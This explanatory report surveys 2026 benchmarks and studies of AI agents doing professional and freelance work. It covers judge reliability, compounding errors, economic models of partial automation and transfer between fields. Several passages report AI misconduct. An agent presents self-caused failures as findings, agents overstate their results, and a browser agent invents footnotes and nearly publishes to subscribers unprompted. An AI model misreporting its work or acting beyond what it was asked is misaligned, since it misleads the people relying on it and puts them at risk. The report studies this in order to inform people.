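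It then tried the judge on two newer models. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.3%. For Opus 4.8, the judge passed 18.8% and the humans 8.3%. The judge's pass rates were therefore two to three times as high as they should have been, although it still ranked the models in nearly the right order. Even if the judge had passed every project that the humans passed, they would have rejected about two-thirds of the GPT-5.5 projects it passed.

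One of GPT-5.5's projects helps to explain the error. The client had asked for a floor plan, several furniture layouts and photorealistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture of the bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator. Its 3D model of the room was malformed and had no surface textures. A judge has to open the 3D file and look around to discover this, and agents are still bad at operating that kind of software, whether they are doing the work or judging it.

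The way the Center tuned the judge may have added to the problem. Work from older models often looked bad, so a judge could reject most of it on appearance. As models get better at making their work look right, appearance becomes a worse guide to whether the work is usable, and a threshold that suited older models becomes too lenient.

Automated judges do better on documents but have the same kind of limit. The grader that Patwardhan and colleagues trained for GDPval agreed with human experts 66% of the time, five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other. The researchers still recommend human graders for the main results.

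### Longer projects were not harder

A popular measure of a model's ability is the estimated length of the tasks it can handle, based on how long they would take a person. This assumes that tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI, which is reasonably accurate in programming.

The Center grouped the Remote Labor Index projects by the freelancer's working time and found that AI models' success stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. Models couldn't transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled person can do fairly quickly. Yet they finished some digital art and programming work in minutes that would have taken a person hours.

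The reason may be that the hours often measure how much manual work a project involves. Brand and Burnham found that many of the ten public projects simply contain a lot of fiddly details. For example, a freelancer took 60 hours to make a 3D model of a pair of earbuds with five short animations. A model that can generate such details with code doesn't need much longer for 60 of them than for ten. But a model that can't identify which notes a piano is playing can't transcribe even a short piece.

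The July data can't show this very precisely. Fable 5 succeeded on 38 projects and the other two models on 20 and 15, so once the projects are divided into groups, each group contains only a few successes, and noise could hide a gentle downward slope. Still, it is hard to see how these results could support a claim that agents can now handle projects of up to a certain number of hours.

### Work in specialised software

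The Remote Labor Index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) tries to cover almost every field in which people work mainly on computers. More than 250 experts contributed projects that had taken them days or weeks. The researchers turned these into 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, from manufacturing to law, and published about a tenth of the tasks.

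Scripts do most of the scoring. A typical script first checks that the work meets a required condition, and only then measures quality. If the task is to program a cutting machine, the script may first check whether the tool would collide with anything. If it would, the score is zero, however accurate the rest of the program is. Otherwise, the script measures how closely the finished surface matches the expert's version. A script can reject good work because it differs from the expert's, so a panel of experts checks the tolerances before the researchers accept a task.

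The public tasks come in three tiers. In the paper's June 2026 results, GPT-5.5 in Codex had the best overall pass rate, 24.0%, and Fable 5 in Claude Code passed 22.0%. GPT-5.5 passed 38.1% of the "Near-Term" tasks but none of the 38 tasks in the hardest tier, "Last-Exam", where the best result by any agent was one task (2.6%). Much stronger models have come out since. The tasks in the hardest tier were also chosen to leave room for future progress, so near-zero scores are unsurprising.

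The same combination of GPT-5.5 and Codex scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, where agents work entirely through text commands. One difference is that many professions use graphical software. Such software is the main tool in 34% of the public tasks in Agents' Last Exam, but agents rarely used it and tended to write their own scripts instead. Sun and colleagues examined the failures of Opus 4.7 in Claude Code and traced about three-quarters of them to misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. They conclude that the agent mostly lacked knowledge of the field, including how a specialist would do the job, so it fell back on improvised scripts.

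Scores varied widely between fields. With partial credit, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 scored roughly 55–85% in computational mathematics and in agriculture and the environment, about 50–55% in business and law, and below 25% in education. The two models come from different companies but had similar strengths and weaknesses. Sun and colleagues suggest that both were trained far more on work close to programming than on specialised professional tasks. That seems plausible, but the education tasks may also be harder, or their grading scripts may be stricter about partial credit.

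Sun and colleagues estimate that the choice of model made about three times as much difference as the choice of scaffold, at least among well-engineered scaffolds. GPT-5.5's pass rate varied from 19.1% to 24.0% across five scaffolds, while the pass rates of 14 models using the same scaffold ranged from 4.3% to 21.1%. If the same is true of freelance projects, better models account for most of the progress there too.

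### Why the tests disagree

The tests differ in almost every respect that could affect a score:

| Test | Source of tasks | Human time | Judge | What counts as success | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Experts wrote them from their own work | 7 hours on average | Experts in the occupation | At least as good as a professional's work | 74%, GPT-5.2 Pro, February 2026 |
| APEX-Agents | Bankers, consultants and lawyers wrote them | 2 hours on average | Language model | Meets the criteria on a checklist | 30%, Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 |
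| Remote Labor Index | Finished freelance projects | 29 hours on average | Trained evaluators | As good as the freelancer's work and acceptable to a client | 41.3%, Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 |
| Agents' Last Exam | Experts' finished projects | Often days or weeks | Mostly scripts | Full marks | 24.0%, GPT-5.5, June 2026 |

The scores in the table differ partly because they date from different months, from February to November 2026. But the scores differed even more widely when the models were the same age. In February 2026, Opus 4.6 had the best score on both the Remote Labor Index (4%) and APEX-Agents (30%). On Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval, it did substantially better than GPT-5.2, which had a win-or-tie rate of 71% in OpenAI's own evaluation.

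The time humans need to complete the tasks doesn't explain the gap either. APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks, but models did much worse on it than on GDPval. The Center found that longer projects in the Remote Labor Index were no harder for AI. Five months earlier, Brand and Burnham had partly attributed the low scores on the index to its longer projects.

In both GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, people judge whether the AI's work is at least as good as a professional's, so most of the gap between the results probably comes from the tasks. GDPval mainly requires research and writing, and its output is usually a document or a spreadsheet. The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index need pictures, sound and 3D models, which AI handled much less well in early 2026. Fable 5.2's large gain on the index fits this explanation, because the model had improved so much at design. Brand and Burnham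 had expected AI to take longer to reach the ceiling on the index than on their other two tests, but the best score on the index then rose about tenfold in nine months.

For APEX-Agents, the selection of tasks, the clutter in the files and the rule for passing probably matter more. A report that gets one important figure wrong can fail a checklist but still win a comparison against a human report with a different mistake. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of tests for AI agents, lists an even stricter measure for this benchmark, the share of tasks that an agent completes in all eight attempts. A client who sends in the same kind of job every week would care more about this than the average.

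The scoring rule can change which model comes first. On AA-Briefcase, another test of office work, Fable 5.2 met 66.1% of the criteria and Opus 5.5 met 61.2%, but Opus 5.5 was slightly ahead in direct comparisons of their finished work. A company choosing between them would have to decide whether it values a complete answer more than a document that people prefer to read.

### What the tests leave out

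Brand and Burnham mainly complain that the tasks are too self-contained. In all three tests they reviewed, the agent gets one set of instructions, works alone and hands in the result. It can't ask what the client meant or show a draft halfway through. A human designer would probably have sent the client a sketch of the ring before finishing it, and the client could have complained about the prongs.

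GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also give the agent exactly the material it needs. This is fairly realistic for freelance work, where the client sends a brief and some files, but less so for an office job, where part of the work is finding out which files matter. Patwardhan and colleagues tested shorter prompts with less context and found that the models did worse. APEX-Agents includes irrelevant files on purpose, though Brand and Burnham can't tell whether this resembles the clutter in a real workplace. The tasks in all three tests are isolated from a company's policies, habits and strategy.

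About 5% of GDPval's tasks have become easier with time because they ask for work from a point of view that is now in the past, such as an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025. An agent with web access can look up what happened.

Other shortcomings made the models look worse than they were. The early computer setups for the Remote Labor Index ran on Linux, which doesn't support Photoshop and some other standard design programs, so agents had to use weaker substitutes. APEX-Agents gave its agents 79 tools to manage, many of which only repackaged ordinary programming tools that the models probably knew better. Some errors therefore overstate the models' ability while others understate it, and no one knows how far they cancel out.

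The tests also cover less than their names suggest. Sun and colleagues mapped other benchmarks onto their own 55 fields and found that GDPval covered 16 and the Remote Labor Index 14. None of these tests include manual work or jobs that consist mostly of talking to people.

Brand and Burnham nevertheless expect models to become more useful in practice as they improve on the tests. They think people will spend more time checking results as agents take over more tasks, and the failure of the automated judge suggests that this checking won't be easy to automate. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI has since tried six models on tasks from its own staff's work, and that none met its standard for an employee.

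## Why does success on set tasks not add up to a whole job?

Most jobs consist of tasks that depend on each other, so a worker who does most of them well may still need constant supervision. Epoch AI's tests on its own work are clear evidence of this because the group judged the models by the standard it applies to its staff.

### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work

In October 2026, Epoch gave six models 11 realistic tasks drawn from its own work. The tasks covered five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much context as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task without human help.

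*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first, with work that met on average 65% of the criteria Epoch would apply to an employee. But if a person had submitted that work, Epoch would have rejected it or asked for revisions on every task. Hong, Burnham and Bye also warn that the score doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, since they may have met the easier criteria and missed the harder ones.

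In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models. It set their token budget, the limit on how much text they could produce, so low that 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A report like this can be clearly written and based on working code, yet leave readers who believe it worse off than if they had no report.

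In another task, Fable 5.1 had to design a graphic and had many examples of Epoch's style. It put so much information into the chart that the chart communicated little. An Epoch designer given the same task produced a clean, simple graphic.

Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch now partly automates this step in its daily work. The 65% average therefore leaves out a task that AI could already do. Fable 5.1 seems able to draw a chart once someone has decided what it should show, but much worse at deciding that itself.

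In November, Hong tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on Epoch's index of general capabilities. None of them met the employee standard. Eleven tasks from one research group are a small sample, and other employers may be less demanding. But the pattern matches the tests of paid work, where models meet most of the criteria and still fail most of the tasks.

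### How small errors add up

Suppose a job has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p regardless of the others, and a single failure spoils the result. The chance of getting the whole job right is then pⁿ, which falls quickly as n grows:

| Success rate per step | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

An agent that gets 95% of steps right would complete only about a third of 20-step jobs. To complete nine out of ten, it would have to get about 99.5% of steps right.

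The formula underestimates the chance of success if the agent or someone else can catch and correct errors. If a check catches nine out of ten errors and the agent repairs them, an error rate of 5% per step falls to 0.5%, and the chance of completing 20 steps rises from 36% to 90%. Correction is how very long pieces of work can succeed. With a one-in-a-million chance of an uncorrectable error in each of its 17 million lines, the first Riemann proof would have had less than a one-in-20-million chance of being flawless. But Lean rejects faulty steps, so Claude could find its errors and try again.

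Office work has few checks of this kind, and an early mistake can affect everything that follows. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-AnalystAgent* (2026) describes a test in which agents answer 80 quantitative questions using real spreadsheets and documents. The company classified 1,567 failed attempts by ten leading models. In 57% of them, the model chose a wrong source or interpretation early and kept justifying it for the rest of the attempt.

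Each model tries every AA-AnalystAgent question five times, and the main score is the share of questions it gets right all five times. In August 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 54%. GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 62.5% by November, according to OpenAI's figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). At that score, it still gave at least one wrong answer on 30 of the 80 questions.

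However, five attempts at the same question are far from independent. In August, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 64% of its attempts. If it had had a 64% chance on every question, it would have got about 11% of the questions right all five times and more than 99% right at least once. It actually got 41% right all five times and 81% right at least once, so it never solved about a fifth of the questions and was right only some of the time on about two-fifths. A user can learn to trust a model with questions it always gets right and to avoid those it always gets wrong. Questions it gets right only sometimes are more troublesome, because one correct answer is weak evidence that the next will be correct.

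In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to measure reliability separately from ability. They took four requirements from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. A reliable agent should behave the same way each time (consistency), cope with changed conditions (robustness), recognise when it is likely to fail (predictability) and do limited damage when it fails (safety). The researchers turned these into 12 measures and applied them to 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models did general assistant tasks, such as finding information on the web, and simulated customer service for an airline. They attempted each task five times, and the researchers reworded the instructions and made some of the tools fail.

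One measure of consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the model's success rate on a task. A task contributes 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails, 0 if it succeeds half the time, and 0.36 if it succeeds in four of five attempts. Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved moderately in customer service and barely on the general tasks. Most models handled broken tools well, but many did worse when a request was reworded. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can approach a problem in more ways.

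By this measure, a model that always fails is perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues chose this deliberately because they want reliability to be independent of ability, but it makes their result easy to misread. If a model goes from never solving a task to solving it four times out of five, its consistency falls even though it has become more useful. The five-out-of-five score on AA-AnalystAgent rewards both ability and consistency, and it rose by more than eight percentage points in three months. The researchers also used only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each, and the newest models they tested, such as GPT-5.5, came before the current ones. Their results show that greater ability doesn't automatically make a model consistent, but they don't show how reliable the models of late 2026 are.

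### What the instructions leave out

A perfectly consistent agent could still do the wrong work if the instructions left out something important. Experienced workers rely heavily on tacit knowledge, which they learned through practice and never wrote down. They know, for example, which client hates long emails or which spreadsheet column nobody trusts.

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes researcher Anson Ho's attempt to automate part of his own job. He asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write an article that he had already written himself, about a survey of AI forecasts. Claude received the data and looked at earlier articles to learn the style. Its first draft had no graphs, omitted some of the survey questions and explained the results with claims it didn't support. Ho gave it about forty comments over two rounds. After the second round, so many small errors remained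 that he would rather have started from scratch. He attributes the failure partly to weak data analysis and partly to Claude not knowing enough about his preferences.

A human colleague would also have needed comments on a first article, but probably fewer on the second. It is less clear that agents improve this way. In a July 2026 report in Epoch AI's *The future of AI*, Benjamin Ou and Greg Burnham had leading models play the board game Earthborne Rangers 30 times. The models did not improve and scored far below expert humans. Office work differs from a board game, and newer models may do better, but an agent that can't learn from 30 games would probably have trouble learning an employer's unwritten rules.

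Some context is written down but hard to assemble. In AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis's test of office work, each project comes with thousands of files, including chat threads, emails, meeting transcripts and data exports. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that the best model at the time, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks. Better search and longer memory could fix much of this, but when information exists only in someone's head, an agent would have to realise it was missing and ask for it.

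In many jobs, the goal is unclear at the start. A client may ask for a market report, read the draft and realise that the real question is whether to enter the market. In a set task, someone has already worked out the goal. Ho gives the example of Epoch's podcast, which staff prepare for mostly by writing questions in advance. Even if Claude became better at writing these questions, staff would still need to understand the guest's answers and think of good follow-up questions on the spot, which requires a sense of what listeners will be curious about.

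Other decisions call for judgement because there is no clear right answer. *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) models AI as a substitute for the skill of carrying out work. In that model, whether AI makes human judgement more valuable depends on the type of judgement. One type is recognising an opportunity to start or improve something. Epoch's results don't fit neatly into a division between execution and judgement, because the AI models were good at suggesting promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments worth running. Designing an experiment involves many small judgements, such as how large a token budget to allow, and a researcher may notice a bad one only because the results look odd.

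### The time people spend checking

Someone has to find these mistakes, and that can use up the time the agent saved. Suppose a task takes a person h hours and checking an agent's version takes c hours. The agent's work is acceptable with probability q, and otherwise the person does the task from scratch. The average time with the agent is

c + (1 − q)h

so the agent saves time only if c is less than qh. For a ten-hour task with q = 50%, a two-hour check brings the average down to seven hours. A six-hour check raises it to 11, which is worse than not using the agent. In practice, people can often repair a flawed draft instead of discarding it, but Ho's experience shows that repairs can cost more than they are worth.

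Checking can become harder as models improve. According to The Decoder, weaker models on AA-Briefcase missed relevant files or returned unusable results, which anyone would notice. Stronger models met the obvious requirements but missed details that emerge only from combining several sources. To catch such an omission, the checker may have to read most of the sources too. Ethan Mollick, who had early access to Fable 5.2, writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that it is as good as human experts at many intellectual tasks, but that its remaining weaknesses are hard to describe because they are no longer simple errors.

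A model's own account of its work is of limited help in judging it. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper the models hadn't seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the improvement from the human researchers' technique, and Owen and Bye warn in their subtitle that AI "will claim otherwise".

Agents would be more useful if they could at least indicate which of their answers people need to check. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish two relevant skills, calibration and discrimination. A model is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it is more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. A model that succeeds on 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help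 people choose which tasks to check. Recent models had become noticeably better calibrated. Their discrimination had generally improved on customer service tasks but not on general assistant tasks, where some of the newest models were worse than older ones.

Someone also has to check the work before a mistake does harm. Ho asked ChatGPT's browser agent to transfer an article to Epoch's newsletter. It copied the main text but made up the footnotes. Its cursor also hovered over the button that would have published the article to more than ten thousand subscribers. The article did not go out, but Ho had to watch and be ready to intervene.

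This helps to explain why coding assistants became popular while they still made many mistakes. The programmer reviews the code before it takes effect, often with the help of tests. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures could be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working on its own. Having another AI do the checking doesn't yet solve the problem, at least for freelance projects, where an automated judge rated the work far too highly.

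### When one weak task lowers the value of the rest

In 1986, the failure of a rubber seal called an O-ring destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*, although most of its other parts worked. The economist Michael Kremer named his 1993 model of production after the seal. The model multiplies the qualities of the tasks together, so doing one task badly reduces the value of all the others.

Suppose a job has five tasks, and its value is the product of how well each one is done. If an AI does four tasks perfectly, with a quality of 1, and the fifth with a quality of 0.5, its average quality is 0.9, but the value of the job is 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, half of what it could be. Alex Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, thinks many jobs work like this.

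In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply the idea to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. If a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend more time on the rest and do them better. Suppose a six-hour job has three tasks, and a person's work on a task has a quality of 0.8 after two hours, 0.9 after three and 0.97 after six. Someone who spends two hours on each task produces a value of 0.8³, or about 0.51.

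Now a machine becomes available that does any of the tasks with a quality of 0.7, which is worse than the person. If it takes over one task, the person can spend three hours on each of the other two, and the value rises to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.7, or about 0.57. If the machine takes over two tasks, the value falls to 0.97 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.48. It therefore makes sense to automate exactly one task, even though the machine is equally good at all three. (This ignores the costs of the machine and the worker. A firm might accept lower quality if it no longer had to pay a salary.)

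While a person still has to do the remaining tasks, better automation can make that person's work more valuable and so raise their wages. Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* gives the example of a lawyer who no longer has to review documents and can think harder about strategy. Gans connects this with a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. Gans doesn't think this outcome is guaranteed, because firms may need fewer lawyers if demand for legal work doesn't grow. Still, if a job's tasks depend on each other in this way, forecasts that only count how many of them AI can do will tend to overstate how many workers AI displaces.

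The O-ring model multiplies together the quality of each task in a job, a simplification that suits some jobs better than others. One bad step by a surgeon can ruin an operation, but a shop assistant who wraps presents badly can still sell plenty. Firms can also work around a weak task by redesigning the product, buying that part elsewhere or splitting one job into two. The economics podcast Empiricrafting concluded that such substitution and reorganisation matter much more across the whole economy. The O-ring model therefore better explains why a firm can't yet remove a particular worker than what happens after firms have had years to reorganise.

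### Why handovers can come suddenly

If whole jobs require near-perfect performance on every task, AI can improve for a long time without taking over any of them, and then take over several in quick succession. In the table above, the chance of completing 100 steps rises from under 1% to 90% as the success rate per step goes from 95% to 99.9%. A benchmark that scored each step separately would show this as a small gain near the maximum score.

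The three-task job behaves similarly. Automating even one task would lower the job's value until the machine's quality reaches about 0.63. Automating a second task becomes worthwhile at about 0.84, and the last one at 0.97. Steady improvement in the machine thus produces three abrupt changes in how the firm works. Gans and Goldfarb find that firms may even have to automate several tasks at once, because automating one changes the benefit of automating another.

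Hong and colleagues expect something like this at Epoch, with people handing over each task once AI reaches the required standard, as they did with the basic charts. In February, Ho gave AI an even chance of being able to rebuild one of Epoch's complex interactive web pages by late 2027, publish an article by mid-2028 and write one to his satisfaction by late 2028 or early 2029. But he didn't expect to lose his job by then, because his work would shift to whatever AI still did badly, which is hard to predict.

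The computer scientist Boaz Barak gives another reason not to be too reassured by models' poor performance on messy work. In *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (Windows on Theory, November 2025), he starts from estimates by METR, a research group that evaluates AI, of the length of software tasks that a model can complete half the time. This length had been doubling about every seven months, which Barak rounds to six. He is sure that models do much worse on real work than on tidy benchmarks, but suspects that this "messiness tax" may simply multiply the length by a constant less than 1.

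If he is right, models improve as fast on messy tasks as on tidy ones but reach any given task length later. With c = 1/8, the delay would be three doublings, or 18 months. Two other comparisons show a similar pattern. GPT-5 could complete tasks of 2 hours and 17 minutes half the time, but the limit for an 80% success rate was 26 minutes. Both limits were growing at about the same rate, so the stricter standard amounted to a delay of a little over a year. For work that requires looking at a screen and clicking, Ho cites limits 40 to 100 times shorter than METR's main figures, again with similar growth, which would mean a delay of about three years.

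Neither comparison is about messiness itself, though, and Barak acknowledges that its effect on the rate of progress is an open question. Few studies had measured AI in real workplaces, and their results were mixed. Outside programming, a task's length may also be a poor guide to its difficulty, as it was in the Remote Labor Index. Multiplying the length by a constant also doesn't adequately describe obstacles such as unwritten preferences or undecided goals.

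Barak also considers how quickly AI might take over the remaining tasks. If the share of tasks that take longer than T hours is proportional to 1/T, every doubling of the task length that AI can handle halves the share it can't do. At one doubling every six months, AI would go from doing half of an industry's tasks to doing 97% in two years. Barak calls this assumption extremely aggressive, partly because it ignores how slowly organisations adopt new technology. Over the past 80 years, the share of automated tasks has grown slowly and steadily.

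Even then, the last few tasks would limit the gains. Barak uses a simple version of a model by the economist Benjamin Jones, in which people still do a fraction ρ of the work and AI does the rest λ times as fast as they could. Productivity then rises by a factor of

1 / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/λ)

If people keep a tenth of the work and AI does the rest ten times as fast as they did, productivity rises about fivefold. If AI were infinitely fast, it would rise tenfold. Any further gain would have to come from the tenth that people still do.

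## Does skill in one field carry over to others, or do fields need their own models?

How soon AI can do the tasks that people still do depends partly on transfer, which is improvement in one field from training in another. If transfer is strong, a company could train a model on mathematics and code and expect its legal and medical work to improve too. Otherwise, the company would have to train for each field separately.

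### Why scores in different fields rise together

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank the models they have in common. A rank correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds, such as a coding test and a mathematics test. A model's rank in mathematics therefore predicts its rank in coding nearly as well as a second coding test would.

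Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from late 2025, offers two explanations for why models' scores in different fields rise together. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated, so raising it improves the model at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them, so developers work on many fields separately before each release.

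The correlations can't tell these worlds apart. Suppose a model's score in each field is g + e, where g is the same in every field and e is specific to one field. The correlation between two fields is then

Var(g) / (Var(g) + Var(e))

If the standard deviation of g is twice that of e, the correlation is 0.8. But g could be either a single underlying ability or the size of a budget that the developer spreads evenly over all fields. In both cases g is higher for newer models, so any comparison that includes both old and new models will produce high correlations. Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates pushes its figures up.

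The two worlds do differ in fields for which nobody has trained a model. In the deep world, scores in such a field would rise along with all the others. In the contingent world, they would stay low until a developer paid for suitable training. Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual to find out which world we are in, but outsiders rarely know what a company's training data contains.

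Differences between companies' models provide weaker evidence. Epoch AI analyzed benchmark scores with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that capture most of the variation between models. The first sum gave positive weight to every major benchmark and captured about half the variation. The second was only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at agentic tasks but relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five were all versions of Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models did not become exceptional at mathematics as a side effect. Epoch AI counts this as modest evidence for the contingent world.

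The Riemann proof shows that Claude's weakness in mathematics did not last, but this fits both explanations, because Anthropic may have started to work on mathematics specifically. Its models still improve unevenly. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score on Epoch AI's general index. Yet Mowshowitz reports that it scored 85.6% on ProgramBench, a programming test, where the older Opus 5.5 scored 91.2%, and 64% on PhysicianBench, where the best earlier Claude model scored 68%. Anthropic attributed the PhysicianBench result to noise. Even so, a large gain in general ability evidently doesn't guarantee a gain in medicine.

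### What happens when researchers train on one field and test on another

Controlled experiments can measure transfer directly, because the researchers know what they trained the model on. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to copies of a small model with 4 billion weights. They trained each copy on 5,000 prompts and varied only the source of the prompts and the type of reward.

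The prompts were competition mathematics problems, questions from many academic fields (mostly science and engineering), or open-ended chatbot requests. The reward came from a verifier, which compares the final answer with a known correct one, or from a reward model, which scores the whole response by how much people would probably like it. Chatbot requests have no correct answer, so only the reward model can score them.

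| Prompts | Reward | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Many academic fields | Verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 |
| Many academic fields | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

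All the scores are percentages. The conversation score is how often a language model judge preferred the copy's answers to a fixed set of reference answers, after an adjustment for length.

In mathematics and programming, neither the prompts nor the reward made much difference. The copy trained on chat requests became about as good at mathematics as the copy trained on mathematics. The mathematics copy gained 24 points in programming, although its prompts included almost no programming. Training in the right field still helped a little on the hardest problems. On AIME, a difficult American competition, the mathematics copy scored 14.3% and the chat copy 11.7%.

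In conversation, by contrast, scores stayed at 35% or below when training used a verifier. An existing model that had trained with a verifier on 46 times as many prompts scored only 30.3%. A verifier checks only the final answer, so it gives no credit for a response that is clear, complete or suited to the person who asked. Scores rose much further when the researchers used both a reward model and more open-ended prompts. A different judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, also scored the chat copy highest, but only 13 points ahead of the mathematics copy, compared with 31 in the table.

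After training on only 1,000 chat requests, the model's mathematics score had already risen to 76.4%, and its programming score had reached its maximum. So few requests could hardly teach competition mathematics, so the model had probably learned the mathematics in pretraining, and reinforcement learning made it better at using what it knew. If so, the experiment shows that careful reasoning carries over between fields, but not that a model can acquire one field's knowledge by practising in another.

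Training in one field can also damage skill in another. When Yin and colleagues trained the chat copy further on mathematics, using a verifier, its conversation score fell from 61.2% to 52.2%. This interference may be one reason the K2 Team trained separate copies of its model for five domains and then merged them.

The training method also affects whether skill carries over. When Yin and colleagues had the original model imitate 5,000 worked mathematics solutions instead of practising, its score on graduate-level science questions fell from 43.4% to 10.1%. Huan, Li and colleagues had found a similar contrast in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) when they trained a model with 14 billion weights on mathematics alone. Skills learned through reinforcement learning carried over to other fields, while imitation often made the model forget general skills.

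Yin and colleagues used models with at most 8 billion parameters and tested single answers, not agents working for hours. Leading models have already had far more training in many fields, so they may have less unused ability to draw out.

### Tasks that developers probably didn't train for

Epoch AI has tried to find tasks that companies are unlikely to have trained their models on. One of its benchmarks consists of puzzles from a game whose name it keeps secret. Epoch AI says models have improved at these puzzles even though developers probably never trained them on the game. Another benchmark, MirrorCode, requires an agent to rebuild a large software package from scratch. Agents do nearly as well in rare programming languages, which have little training text, as in common ones.

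Both results suggest that models can do more than they have practised. But a rare programming language shares most of its logic with common ones, and a puzzle has a definite answer, much like the problems in a model's training. Epoch AI is less sure how well skills carry over to tasks whose results are hard to check.

Earthborne Rangers, the board game in which models failed to improve over 30 games in July 2026, is a more demanding test. The player explores a wilderness and can complete up to 21 objectives, and "fatigue" removes cards from the deck until the day ends. Agents could take notes between games, but their weights stayed fixed. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reports that an expert suffers about 0.6 fatigue per round and random play about 3.5. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both suffered 2.1, so their days lasted about half as long as the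 expert's. They also kept using similar decks instead of trying others. A strategy guide helped them complete only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, although a more detailed guide later helped more.

Epoch AI measures learning by comparing a model's best score after ten games with its score when it has only two. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, the difference was zero or negative in July. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from the extra practice in one version of the test, and other leading models gained two or three. Better notes seem to account for much of the improvement. The leading models also scored above the median of the 13 people who completed Epoch AI's human trial.

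GPT-6 Astra did even better at first, with perfect scores on more than half its attempts, because it discovered how to exploit one overpowered card. The best human player had used the same card. Epoch AI now bans the card to measure play more broadly. Finding a winning trick is a form of learning, so it seems a little unfair to hold the discovery against Astra, but a trick in one game is little evidence of how well a model would learn a job.

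Models have also improved quickly at Slay the Spire, a better-known card game. Epoch AI's Benjamin Ou and Simon Chen reported in October 2026 that leading models, which could barely beat it a few months earlier, now won more than 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. Players have written a lot about this game online, so the improvement is weaker evidence of transfer.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, is more pessimistic about transfer. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that models generalise much worse than people do, and that test scores hide this because developers who want a new model to score well look at the tests when they decide what to train it on. He compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best at it. The other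 practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks that models resemble the first, with even more practice.

His argument explains why a model could top the benchmarks and still fall short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee. It explains the later results less well, because models got better at the secret game even though nobody seems to have trained them for it. The analogy also leaves out how many subjects a model is trained on. A student who had spent 10,000 hours on each of a thousand subjects might generalise badly and still be extremely useful, because few tasks would be unfamiliar. Whether companies can afford to cover that many subjects then depends on what each one costs.

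### General models that overtook specialised ones

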